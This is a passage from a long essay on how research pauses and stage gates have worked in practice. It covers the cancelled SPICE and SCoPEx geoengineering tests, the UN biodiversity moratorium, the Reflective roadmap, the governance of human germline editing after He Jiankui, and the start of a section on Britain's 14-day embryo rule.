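
Critics of gain-of-function research fear what a single experiment might create, but hardly anyone feared that from SPICE, the British geoengineering project with the balloon. Its team planned to pump about 150 litres of water, roughly two bathfuls, to a height of one kilometre and release it over a deserted field. But the equipment was a one-twentieth scale model of a system for putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which starts about 15 kilometres up. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) quotes a letter from campaign groups who were worried about where the test might lead. They told the minister for climate policy that Britain seemed to be preparing for a "very high-risk technological path" instead of cutting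 emissions.

### The SPICE stage gate

SPICE began in 2010 with money from three British research councils. Most of the project was desk and laboratory work on which particles to use and how they would affect the climate. The balloon would show engineers how a long tether moves in the wind, so they could improve their models of a 20-kilometre tether. The councils paid for the rest of the project but held back the money for the balloon until the team passed a stage gate.

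In June 2011, the review panel found that the test fully met two of its five criteria, safety and compliance with regulations. Slides by the panel's chair (Macnaghten 2023, *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*) list the other three as "passed pending", so the team had more to do.

The communication criterion required the team to write a plan for informing people living near the site. The criterion on future uses required the team to keep an up-to-date document on the risks, ethics and social effects of solar geoengineering. The last criterion covered the views of the public and of interested groups. Pidgeon's team had already consulted members of the public, but SPICE still had to talk to groups such as regulators, businesses and environmental organisations.

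The councils postponed the flight in 2011 while the team did this work. In May 2012 they still had not given the go-ahead, and the team cancelled the flight.

The panel never refused permission, but nobody had set a date for a final answer, and SPICE was due to last only about three and a half years. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, Matthew Watson, the lead scientist, said another postponement would be "a de facto cancellation" because the results would be worth less the later they came. The default was not to run the test, and the project was running out of time, so the councils could end the test without ever deciding against it.

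### Why the team gave up

Members of the team and outside scientists gave different reasons for the cancellation. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, said the councils had "taken a very long time" and the team had had enough of waiting. The climate scientist Peter Cox pointed out that the team had never cleared the gate, which he thought was reason enough to postpone the test, but this doesn't explain why the team stopped trying.

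Watson first noted that no international agreement covered this kind of research. He thought even a harmless demonstration was "somewhat premature", but added that many of his colleagues disagreed.

He also described a patent application for the delivery system, filed before SPICE. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names the applicants as Hunt, his Cambridge colleague Chris Burgoyne and Peter Davidson, who ran a consulting firm. Hunt said they expected no income and would put any into a charitable trust. But the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the project, and many were uncomfortable because the team had promised not to profit from its results and a patent cast doubt on that promise.

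Pidgeon and colleagues consider the patent the main reason for the cancellation, while SRM360's *SPICE*, a short history on an information site about solar geoengineering, lists the patent and the missing rules as reasons without ranking them. All the partners agreed to cancel, although many did not share Watson's view that the test was premature. The patent and the shortage of time probably did most to unite them.

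None of the panel's five criteria covered patents, but the stage gate still helped by delaying the flight, a benefit nobody had planned. If the balloon had gone up in 2011, some of the team might have found out about the patent only afterwards.

### What members of the public would allow

Pidgeon and colleagues ran day-and-a-half workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham with 32 people in total. The recruiters did not mention geoengineering. On the first day, participants discussed climate change and possible responses, including putting particles in the stratosphere. On the second, they heard about the balloon, wrote down questions and put them to a SPICE engineer.

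Almost all participants would let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with using the particles. Participants also wanted governments to be working on international rules already, and asked what would happen after a successful test. One participant thought the team should find out whether the technique would work before developing a way to deliver the particles.

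These people could separate an experiment from the technology it served, which counts against the idea that accepting a small step means accepting the large one. But the workshop presented the balloon as strictly limited research, which probably made it easier to accept. Macnaghten also describes seven later discussion groups, in which people doubted that research would stay separate from deployment. They thought the effects would become clear only once the technology was in use.

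Scientists could not agree on the boundary either. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) describes several attempts to draw it. Edward Parson, a lawyer, and David Keith, a leading geoengineering researcher, proposed two limits based on physical effects. They would allow experiments below the lower limit and ban those above the upper one, where the effect on the environment would be detectable. The climate scientist Alan Robock preferred to draw the line between laboratory and outdoor experiments, with extra scrutiny for anything outdoors. An international group convened by the Royal Society tried to settle the matter but failed.

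SPICE would have fallen well below Parson and Keith's lower limit, yet Keith called it "a very misguided way to start experimentation". He objected that it aimed only to make delivery cheaper, when the open questions were about environmental risk and who would be in control. Even Keith, who wanted a limit based on physical effects, judged this test by its purpose, which is a reason to doubt that any such limit would settle the argument.

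### SCoPEx

Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch planned a different experiment at Harvard, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). It would release a small amount of material in the lower stratosphere and measure the effects, including any on ozone. Its designers calculated that it would affect the climate less than a single airliner flight. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) write in *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?* that it would have been the world's first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection, which means adding reflective particles to the stratosphere.

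Harvard set up an external advisory committee for SCoPEx in 2019, about five years after the researchers had the idea for the experiment, as Frumkin and Peng reported in The Harvard Crimson. The committee planned to review the project's finances, scientific merit and legality, and to consult the public. A former chair writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that the committee came too late to influence the early choices. Outsiders saw it as an afterthought, and some accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment.

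In 2021 the team planned a test flight from Sweden. Kahn and Levien (2021), in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*, report that the team postponed it after the Saami Council, an Indigenous peoples' group, objected. Campaigners say instead, in Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), that the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight.

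The researchers told the committee in late 2023 that they would suspend the project. In March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was "no longer pursuing the experiment" (quoted in Harvey, 2024, *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*). SCoPEx never flew, and the public consultation never took place. In its closing statement (forwarded to a mailing list by Lockley, 2024, as *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*), the committee advised Harvard to identify "clear criteria and decision points" for any future launch. After ten years, the project still seems to have lacked a proper go or no-go point.

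Ending an experiment this way can make researchers less open. One of the lead investigators told an interviewer that if they tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". The former chair fears that other researchers will draw the same lesson and work out of public view.

In 2024, elected officials in Alameda, California, voted to stop a smaller test, in which scientists were spraying salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to study how to brighten clouds. Legal Planet's writer respects the vote but thinks it resulted partly from poor consultation. Right or wrong, the officials decided whether the test should go ahead, which Harvard and the British research councils never did for theirs.

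### The 2010 decision on biodiversity

The broadest postponement came from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty. In October 2010 its members adopted a text that campaigners call a moratorium. According to the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the text invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and proper consideration of the risks. The request applies as long as there are no effective global controls.

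The text makes an exception for small studies in a controlled setting, if researchers need specific data and have first assessed the possible effects. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (2019), interprets the text as usually excluding the smallest experiments. On that reading, it would not have applied to an experiment with two bathfuls of water.

The members did not say who would judge whether the scientific basis was adequate, or by when. In 2012 they reaffirmed the text, noting that significant gaps remained in knowledge about the effects on biodiversity and that there were no effective global controls. They asked for an update on the likely effects and existing rules, which was published in 2016. They also invited governments to report what they had done about the text. After two requests, only five countries had responded: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and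 Bolivia. In a 2016 decision, reproduced by the treaty database InforMEA, the members noted that "very few Parties responded". Scientists also seem to have taken little notice of the text. When Watson cancelled the balloon 19 months after the text was adopted, he said that no international agreements existed.

The members reaffirmed the text again in 2024 and urged one another to carry it out. The campaign group ETC Group welcomes this as a stronger decision in *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024). It also reports that Saudi Arabia alone forced the removal of a paragraph expressing deep concern about uncontrolled field experiments. The United States, where much of the research is done, has never joined the Convention.

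The members decided in 2010 to wait. They noted in 2012 that the science and the controls were still lacking, and they have since confirmed the decision. The SPICE and SCoPEx teams decided only about their own projects. The British councils never ruled on the balloon, and Harvard never had to rule on releasing particles. Neither project resumed, but the next team to propose an outdoor test has no ruling to follow or challenge.

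Supporters of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement want a decision now. Hundreds of researchers signed the proposal, which called for an end to public funding of research in the field. It sets no threshold, so it avoids the problem of an unclear one. Governments have not acted together on the question. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, counts two proposed resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly, which adopted neither. Campaigners credit countries of the Global South with blocking the 2024 resolution, which they saw as an attempt to make the technology respectable.

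### What has grown and what has stopped

Geoengineering has grown a good deal since two of its best-known small experiments were cancelled. If small experiments lead to large ones, the cancellations should have slowed the field. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on its Exploring Climate Cooling programme. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes them as deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

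Outdoor results from SPICE or SCoPEx cannot explain any of this growth, because neither experiment flew. Joshua Elliott of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, who organised the Reykjavik meeting, explained the growth to Heatmap by saying that the world had passed every reasonable point at which existing climate policy could work, and he called Donald Trump's second election a "nail in the coffin". If he is right, people are turning to geoengineering because they have lost hope in the alternatives, and they might have done so without any experiments.

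Albert Lin's version of the worry, that research creates a group who will lobby for development, looks stronger. Stardust's investors will presumably profit most if governments buy and use its particles, so they have a reason to argue for deployment that no university team had in 2012. However, nobody has yet shown that a government changed its policy because of such a financial motive.

Some efforts have also met resistance or run short of money. Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits", had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). Mexico announced in 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments after the company released balloons there. Tennessee and Florida have since passed laws against releasing substances to change the weather or the amount of sunlight. Mexico and the two states acted without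 waiting for a threshold, and the legislators had not promised to reconsider when better evidence arrived.

So far, research has led to more research and to a commercial venture, but not to deployment on a scale that would cool the planet. The claim that research leads to use has not had a hard test, which would require a funded, staffed outdoor programme, an unwelcome result, and a decision about whether to stop.

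ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) provides some evidence of how governments might behave at that point. It describes three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. None of the three groups could agree on rules for stratospheric aerosol injection. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. Real diplomats might behave better or worse, but the simulations suggest that small experiments could lead to large ones without any lobbying, because a government that wants to keep going can always call the next step research.

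### The Reflective roadmap

In September 2026 an organisation called Reflective published a plan of 45 research activities, in four phases, to get from models to a decision. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, says the plan borrows the logic of clinical trials, in which researchers learn what they can at a small scale before moving to a riskier one.

| Phase | Main work | What comes before the next phase |
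|---|---|---|
| 0 (now) | Models, laboratory studies, engineering and existing observations | Preparation of instruments and models |
| 1 | Small outdoor releases, about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, to see how particles form and grow | A gate |
| 2 | A larger, sustained release, to see how winds carry the particles around the world | A gate |
| 3 | "Monitored cooling", a slow increase that the operators could pause or reverse | None |

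The programme must pass three tests at each gate before it moves to the next phase. First, the research must have made projections meaningfully more precise. Second, those projections must show at least one scenario in which the technology would reduce climate risks. Third, the next phase must be expected to resolve doubts that still matter, and the systems to run it responsibly must be in place. If the programme fails any test, researchers repeat the work or the programme stops.

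Gruener estimates that reaching an informed decision about Phase 3 would take at least ten years and at least $370 million. These estimates assume that funders start soon, coordinate their spending and avoid delays.

The main scientific problem is that models differ by about a factor of two on how much cooling a given amount of sulphur would produce. Gruener expects Phase 1 to reduce this uncertainty by about a quarter, and Phases 1 and 2 together to reduce it by about two-thirds. As an invented example, if estimates of the cooling from some injection ranged from 0.5°C to 1°C, Phase 1 would narrow that 0.5°C range to about 0.38°C, and Phase 2 would narrow it to about 0.17°C. More of the improvement would come from the larger release in Phase 2, so the most useful experiments are also the ones critics would find hardest to distinguish from deployment.

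The plan does much better than SPICE on one point, since people would know the questions at each gate years in advance. It also allows for the answer to be no. But Gruener describes gates only after Phase 1 and after Phase 2, and none at the step from models to the open air, where SPICE and SCoPEx both failed. Ten tonnes of sulphur dioxide is also much more provocative than two bathfuls of water.

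The gates are also unfinished. Reflective says it is not its role to write the specific criteria or judge whether a programme has met them. It leaves both to "independent stakeholders", who should agree before the next phase begins. That is better than having an organisation that promotes the research also judge the results, but a drug company runs its trials knowing which regulator will rule on them, and no such regulator exists here. The players in ARIA's simulations could not even agree on a framework. If the real stakeholders cannot agree either, the programme could stay in Phase 1 for as long as someone funds it, because researchers can repeat the work after a failed gate.

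### Warming past 1.5°C

People often name warming of 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris climate agreement, as the point at which the world should reconsider geoengineering. According to Heatmap, the United Nations now acknowledges that keeping warming below that level is out of reach. That has changed how people discuss geoengineering, and probably how it is funded, but it does not seem to have led any international body to decide. ARIA wrote in November 2026 that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use the technology. In December, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) took it as given that the world had not decided.

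Governments adopted 1.5°C as a goal for limiting warming, without committing to make a decision about reflecting sunlight if they missed it. The goal is also a poor trigger for a decision because it refers to an average over many years, so there is no single day on which the world passes it and a government has to act. And although the amount of warming might affect how much people want cooling, it has no bearing on whether the cooling would be safe.

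Governments may also believe they can safely wait. According to Lazard's collection, injecting particles could start to lower global temperatures within months, while the effects on rainfall in some regions remain uncertain. That makes geoengineering look like an option to reserve for an emergency. But if Gruener is right that an informed decision takes at least ten years of research, a government that waits for the emergency will have to decide without the evidence it needs.

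The outcome so far is *lapsed*. The British research councils and Harvard never made the choices they had postponed, and the members of the biodiversity treaty have reviewed the evidence without saying what would meet their conditions. The default of "stop" has mostly held. With no agreed standard and no deadline, it is hard to see how the treaty decision would ever come due, though a defender of the treaty could reply that it is not due yet because the conditions are plainly unmet. The label would change to *eroded* if successive national permits let outdoor tests grow until they cooled the planet, and to *pre-empted* if a single government or company went ahead first.

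## Human germline editing: whether a pause binds those who never agreed to it

A scientist has already edited the human germline, whereas no government or company has yet tried solar geoengineering on a scale that would noticeably cool the planet. In November 2018 He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had set two conditions for any such attempt, and he went ahead without waiting for either to be met.

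### The two conditions of 2015

The science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted the first summit in Washington in December 2015. The summit's organisers wrote in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Regulators would also have to oversee any use.

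The second condition went further than anything at Asilomar, where Baltimore had ruled out discussing the genetic engineering of people. Under the 2015 terms, even a safe technique would have to wait until the public agreed. But the organisers did not say how broad the consensus had to be, whether it had to be national or global, or who would declare that it existed. They asked the academies to create a permanent forum, which would discuss and advise but not make binding decisions. They also accepted that each nation has final authority over work on its territory, so one country could approve what the rest of the world rejected.

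### How the consensus condition changed

Four later groups of experts rewrote the terms.

| Source of the wording | Technical condition | Social condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 summit | Safety and efficacy questions resolved | "Broad societal consensus" on the proposed use |
| 2017 US report | Credible data on risks and benefits | "Broad ongoing participation and input by the public" |
| 2018 summit | Standards for laboratory evidence and accuracy | "Attention to societal effects" |
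| 2020 commission | Reliable, precise edits without unwanted changes | "Widespread societal engagement and approval" |
| 2023 summit | "Reasonable standards for safety and efficacy" | Legal approval and responsible governance, with the public debate still open |

The US National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) concluded that clinical trials "might be permitted" after much more research. It listed ten requirements, including a serious disease, no reasonable alternative and plans to follow the children and their descendants. The public would have a continuing say, but its agreement was no longer a condition. According to the report, people could accept the list for opposite reasons, since supporters would see a responsible way forward and opponents might expect the criteria to be too strict for any trial to meet.

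Karnofsky hopes if-then commitments will produce this kind of agreement, but the agreement also moved the discussion from whether to edit embryos towards how. The National Academies announced the report in *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), adding that caution "does not mean prohibition". In *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, the critics Lowthorp and Darnovsky (2017) asked whether the academies were knocking on a closed door or "throwing it wide open".

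The consensus condition was weakest in 2018. Baltimore chaired the committee for the second summit, which opened in Hong Kong just after the news about the twins. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the committee still called clinical use irresponsible "at this time", but it did not mention consensus. It also said it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps that would take germline editing from the laboratory to clinical trials.

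Greely, the law professor who had counted scientists' moratoria, thought this was a serious omission. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019), he warned that people could take the statement to mean that the public may comment but scientists will decide. He also criticised a committee member, George Daley of Harvard Medical School, for seeking a "universal agreement amongst scientists and clinicians" without inviting anyone else to join it.

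Editing had become more precise since 2015, which gave the committee some new evidence on the first condition but no reason to drop the second. If a regulator had then approved a trial on the 2018 terms, the decision would have counted as redefined.

The 2020 commission restored the requirement for public approval, although it considered the means of getting it to be outside its remit. Three years later, the organisers of the third summit, in London, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said that public debate was still needed to help decide whether anyone should use it. Their minimum conditions, in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), included legal approval. A law is easier to recognise than a consensus because a legislature passes it on a known date, but a single permissive country could pass one.

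### What He Jiankui did and who knew

He Jiankui used CRISPR to disable a gene in embryos, aiming to make the children resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third child. He told a reporter in January 2026 that all three were "healthy, beautiful babies", but according to The New York Times (2026), nobody has independently assessed them.

Greely names seven academics in the United States who had hints or direct knowledge of the project, including Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar. All seven said they had talked to He about editing embryos and discouraged him. Several suspected he might go ahead anyway, and a few knew about the pregnancies months before the announcement, but none of them disclosed this.

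Matthew Porteus of Stanford said he had considered telling someone but did not know where to go. He had served on the committee that wrote the 2017 report and helped organise the Hong Kong summit, so if he did not know whom to tell, few scientists would have. The 2020 commission recommended an international channel for reporting such concerns to national authorities. This would give scientists somewhere to go if they were willing to inform on colleagues, but Greely points out that they might lose friends and collaborators, or face a lawsuit.

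The published reports also left room to argue that the work was allowed. A researcher could treat the ten requirements of 2017 as a checklist and judge a project against it without asking anyone else. The summit's organisers initially left open whether He's work met the published standards. In the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), issued on the eve of the summit, they cited the 2017 report and a British one, and wrote that whether his protocols conformed to them "remains to be determined".

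It is hard to see how the project could have passed. The 2017 committee would have allowed edits only to genes that cause or strongly predispose someone to a serious disease, and only where no reasonable alternative existed. It had also asked for as much transparency as patients' privacy allowed, but He had worked in secret. Two days later, the organisers called the work irresponsible, citing faults including an inadequate medical reason, a poor study design and a failure to protect the people involved. They did not cite the lack of public consensus. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018), campaigners called the lack of consensus a violation of a key provision from 2015.

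### Punishment after the event

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and he lost his funding. A court then found him guilty of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000 at the time), a figure reported in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. In early 2019, Greely called the work only "apparently" illegal in China. An amendment to Chinese criminal law, in force since March 2021, removed that doubt by making it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

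The Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the 2015 summit, but it had no power to arrest anyone who ignored the pause. The pause could influence people who cared about their colleagues' opinion, but even this did not work as intended with He Jiankui, who Greely thinks expected colleagues to hail him as a pioneer. Calling something irresponsible "at this time" implies that it may later become respectable, which could encourage an ambitious person to be first.

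Greely wanted scientists to shun He Jiankui so that nobody would copy him. No other births from edited embryos have come to light, so the punishment may have worked, but other births could be secret, as He's project was until after the twins were born. By Greely's account, Cline lost positions and grants after his unauthorised gene therapy in 1980, yet this did not deter He almost four decades later.

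### The 2019 dispute over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of germline editing. They included Eric Lander, who led the Broad Institute research centre, two of CRISPR's inventors, and Paul Berg. They wanted governments to promise publicly not to approve any clinical use unless conditions were met, and suggested a period of about five years. *Time* noted that they were asking countries for laws or regulations, whereas the 2015 proposal had asked researchers to hold back. Some of the 18 had signed the 2015 statement and thought, after He's announcement, that it had failed.

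Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR, did not sign. She told BioCentury, a biotechnology news outlet, that a moratorium is "of indefinite length and provides no pathway towards possible responsible use". Her first complaint seems unfair, since the proposal named a period of years, but her second is stronger. Lander said the group thought it would take five years to resolve the safety issues and set up a framework for governance. But BioCentury's *Talk less, do more* (2019) objected that nobody had promised money for the safety experiments, or agreed on who would do them and the criteria for judging them.

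Greely thought the argument was partly "political theater". Scientists had already said that nobody should use germline editing until certain conditions were met, which was a moratorium in all but name. He did not object to calling it a moratorium if that helped regain public trust, provided that social acceptance was one of the conditions.

The difference may matter more than Greely acknowledged, because Lander's group asked governments to bind themselves. A government can license clinics, prosecute doctors and cut off funds, even when the people affected never accepted the scientists' terms. But about 30 countries already had laws or rules against the practice, so the moratorium would have added most in countries without them. Those governments were free to refuse the pledge and might have done so.

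A five-year pause from the date of that call would have ended in March 2024. In May 2025, three organisations for gene and cell therapy asked for ten more years in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). Their reasons were safety and the lack of a compelling medical need or an ethical consensus. Many of their members develop treatments for patients' body cells, so they have expertise in the risks and a commercial reason to protect their field from scandal.

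Their proposal also includes measures against people who reject a pause, such as stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unauthorised work, and limits on access to the equipment and materials. Patent owners can help too. The Broad Institute says that its written licences for CRISPR tools prohibit germline modification, although non-profit and government laboratories do not need a licence for internal research.

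The ten-year length looks arbitrary, however. In an accompanying editorial, the same organisations estimated that research to understand the risks fully would take "much more than a decade", so the pause would end before the evidence was ready.

### Research on embryos and pregnancies

People disagree about what scientists agreed to pause. The organisers of the 2015 summit said that basic research, including on embryos, "is clearly needed and should proceed", provided that nobody used the edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The organisers of the 2023 summit repeated that basic research should continue, and called editing "heritable" only when the embryos, eggs or sperm were intended for reproduction.

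Journalists sometimes described the halt more broadly than the 2019 group did. Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* quotes the group as asking for a moratorium on "all clinical uses of human germline editing". MIT Technology Review called this a demand for a total ban on germline editing, which would cover laboratory research too.

The confusion came back in June 2026, when a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University posted a study of edited embryos that it never intended to implant. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing specialist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that Egli's team may have broken it. Any such agreement would have been stricter than the summit statements. Researchers in Oregon had edited embryos by 2017, and researchers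 in China have used Egli's newer method on them since then.

Komor's worry makes more sense as a prediction that the study will open "the floodgates" to enhancement. Every improvement in editing embryos in the laboratory also makes it more practical to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, opposes a ban on laboratory work like Egli's but supports at least a temporary moratorium on heritable use.

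### What the Columbia study found

CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and human embryos are bad at repairing such cuts. In 2020, Egli's team used it on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost a whole chromosome. In the new study, the team used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA while cutting at most one strand. They altered a gene that affects cholesterol and two that affect haemoglobin, and watched the embryos for six or seven days.

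In some experiments, the edit reached every cell of the embryo and development appeared normal, which is an advance. But the team also described several dangers in Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, which accompanied publication in *Nature* in September. Some embryos lost large pieces of chromosomes, though this happened much less often than with CRISPR. The editor also made unintended changes at other sites as the embryos grew, which left some as mosaics, with different DNA in different cells. Embryos stopped developing when some editors were present at high levels as RNA.

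Mosaicism is especially hard to detect because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If ten of an embryo's 100 cells carried a harmful change and the clinic tested five at random, it would miss the change about 58 per cent of the time.

The 2020 commission set a demanding standard, which included no sign of mosaicism and no more new mutations than in comparable unedited embryos. It wanted researchers to show that they could reliably produce and select such embryos in a large group. The Columbia results fall well short of that standard, and Egli concluded that it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients.

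The findings also became less reassuring between June and September. Scientific American wrote that the embryos in the first version had no large deletions, but the published study reported some. The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, an essay by two bioethicists, had warned that the early publicity made the technology seem safer and more inevitable than the evidence supported.

Bad results like these can show whether a field is able to stop. Egli reported them plainly and expects them to discourage clinical use. But Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company that advertised with the slogan "have your best baby", had already agreed in June to support the next stage of his research, which will look for ways to avoid mosaics and test editing on embryos of about 100 cells. Continuing laboratory research is consistent with every summit statement. The field's ability to stop would face a harder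 test if an investor wanted to start a pregnancy despite such results.

### Companies that want to go further

The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported renewed interest in gene-edited children among venture capitalists, entrepreneurs and people worried about falling birth rates. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic conditions. Bootstrap Bio has made intelligence part of its pitch. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, has started a successor, Origin Genomics.

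The medical market for germline editing is small. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so the best case for editing is a couple whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Researchers who studied 19 disorders estimated in 2019 that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands of couples whose embryos would all inherit sickle cell disease, but American investors are unlikely to have them in mind as customers.

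At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, presented a slide stating that germline modification is "only for enhancement". He meant changes such as greater height or intelligence. These traits depend on many genes, and the 2020 commission did not think scientists knew enough to try changing them. The expert groups wrote their technical conditions mainly for rare diseases, but much of the commercial interest is in uses that the commission ruled out.

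Some of these companies have also looked for places with looser rules. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. A founder of Bootstrap Bio suggested running trials of adult gene editing in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad. Origin Genomics, by contrast, says it will work only in the United States and obey its laws. A national ban can do little about a company that is willing to work abroad, though none of this is evidence that a company has started a pregnancy.

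### The American rider

The United States stops edited pregnancies indirectly. On 18 December 2015, two weeks after the first summit, Congress passed a spending law with an added provision, or rider. The rider bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from using federal money to review research that intentionally creates or modifies an embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". A clinic cannot legally run a trial without that review. Congress has renewed the rider every year since. A separate rule denies federal funds to research that creates or destroys embryos, but privately funded laboratories such as Egli's can still do that work.

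Hurlbut thinks the rider has "held a line" and given society time for a debate. It has worked well as a default because it has kept edited pregnancies out of American clinics without requiring agreement on the ethics. But it also prevents the one body that could assess an application from looking at the evidence. In the terms of the worked example, q is zero for as long as Congress renews the rider, because nobody can approve even a safe and acceptable use. The deferral therefore has the same value as a ban.

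Elected representatives vote on the rider every year, and a defender could argue that this is more democratic than any summit. But the rider is about 100 words in a much larger spending bill, and representatives vote on it without deciding whether the safety evidence is good enough or whether Americans want the technology.

The rider could also lapse, because Congress has to renew it each year. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to have it revised, and people at the Berkeley meeting discussed its possible removal. If Congress left it out one year, the FDA could begin to consider applications. The agency would assess whether the treatment was safe and effective, but nobody would have to determine whether there was a societal consensus.

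### Who could say that the conditions are met

Scientists disagree about how soon the technical condition will be met. Berry said that, with enough money, someone could implant edited embryos abroad in 12 to 24 months. In June 2025, the fertility specialist Paula Amato, who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. Bruce Levine, speaking for one of the organisations behind the ten-year moratorium, thought making it safe would take at least ten years. Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped to organise all three summits, says only that it is "definitely getting there". The 2020 commission wanted an international scientific panel to judge such claims before any clinical use, which would at least separate the judgment from the people who stand to gain.

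The commission proposed no equivalent judge for the social condition, and opinion polls are a poor substitute. Berry presented a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. People can hold both views, or they may have understood the questions differently, but someone who wanted to announce a consensus could quote the first result and leave out the second. A Dutch group that reviewed a decade of such studies found that participants were mostly white and highly educated, and that researchers often didn't ask about the values behind participants' opinions.

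Egli says that scientists can provide the data and then "let others take over", and legislatures are the obvious candidates. The Guardian (2026) reports that 70 countries have laws against germline editing and that no country allows it, so law is now the main barrier to edited pregnancies. Those laws bind people who never accepted the summit's terms, but only within each country's borders.

He Jiankui pre-empted the decision in 2018 by creating gene-edited babies, but the pause then resumed, and whether anyone should be allowed to do this again is still undecided. The technical condition for ending the pause has not been met, though it is getting closer. If scientists meet it, a company would need only one willing government to claim legal approval, and nobody has the authority to rule that the world had not agreed.

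## Limits set before anyone could cross them: embryo culture and mirror life

The organisers of the germline-editing summits left the decision for later, and He Jiankui went ahead before anyone had made it. Some critics of deferral would rather agree limits early, before anyone can cross them or has invested in doing so. Britain did this for embryo research in 1990, when it banned growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. In 2024 a group of biologists tried to do the same for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. The British rule is the better test of whether such limits last, because scientists can now reach the 14-day limit.

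### Why Britain chose 14 days

The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and the government soon had to decide what scientists could do with embryos outside the body. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* dates the government's committee of inquiry, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to 1982. According to *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows, the committee had to weigh the potential benefits of research against fears of "unscrupulous scientists" and the claim that embryos deserve special protection in law.

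In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research for up to 14 days. Its biological reason was the primitive streak, a band of cells that appears at about that time and marks where the body's axis will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet a single individual.

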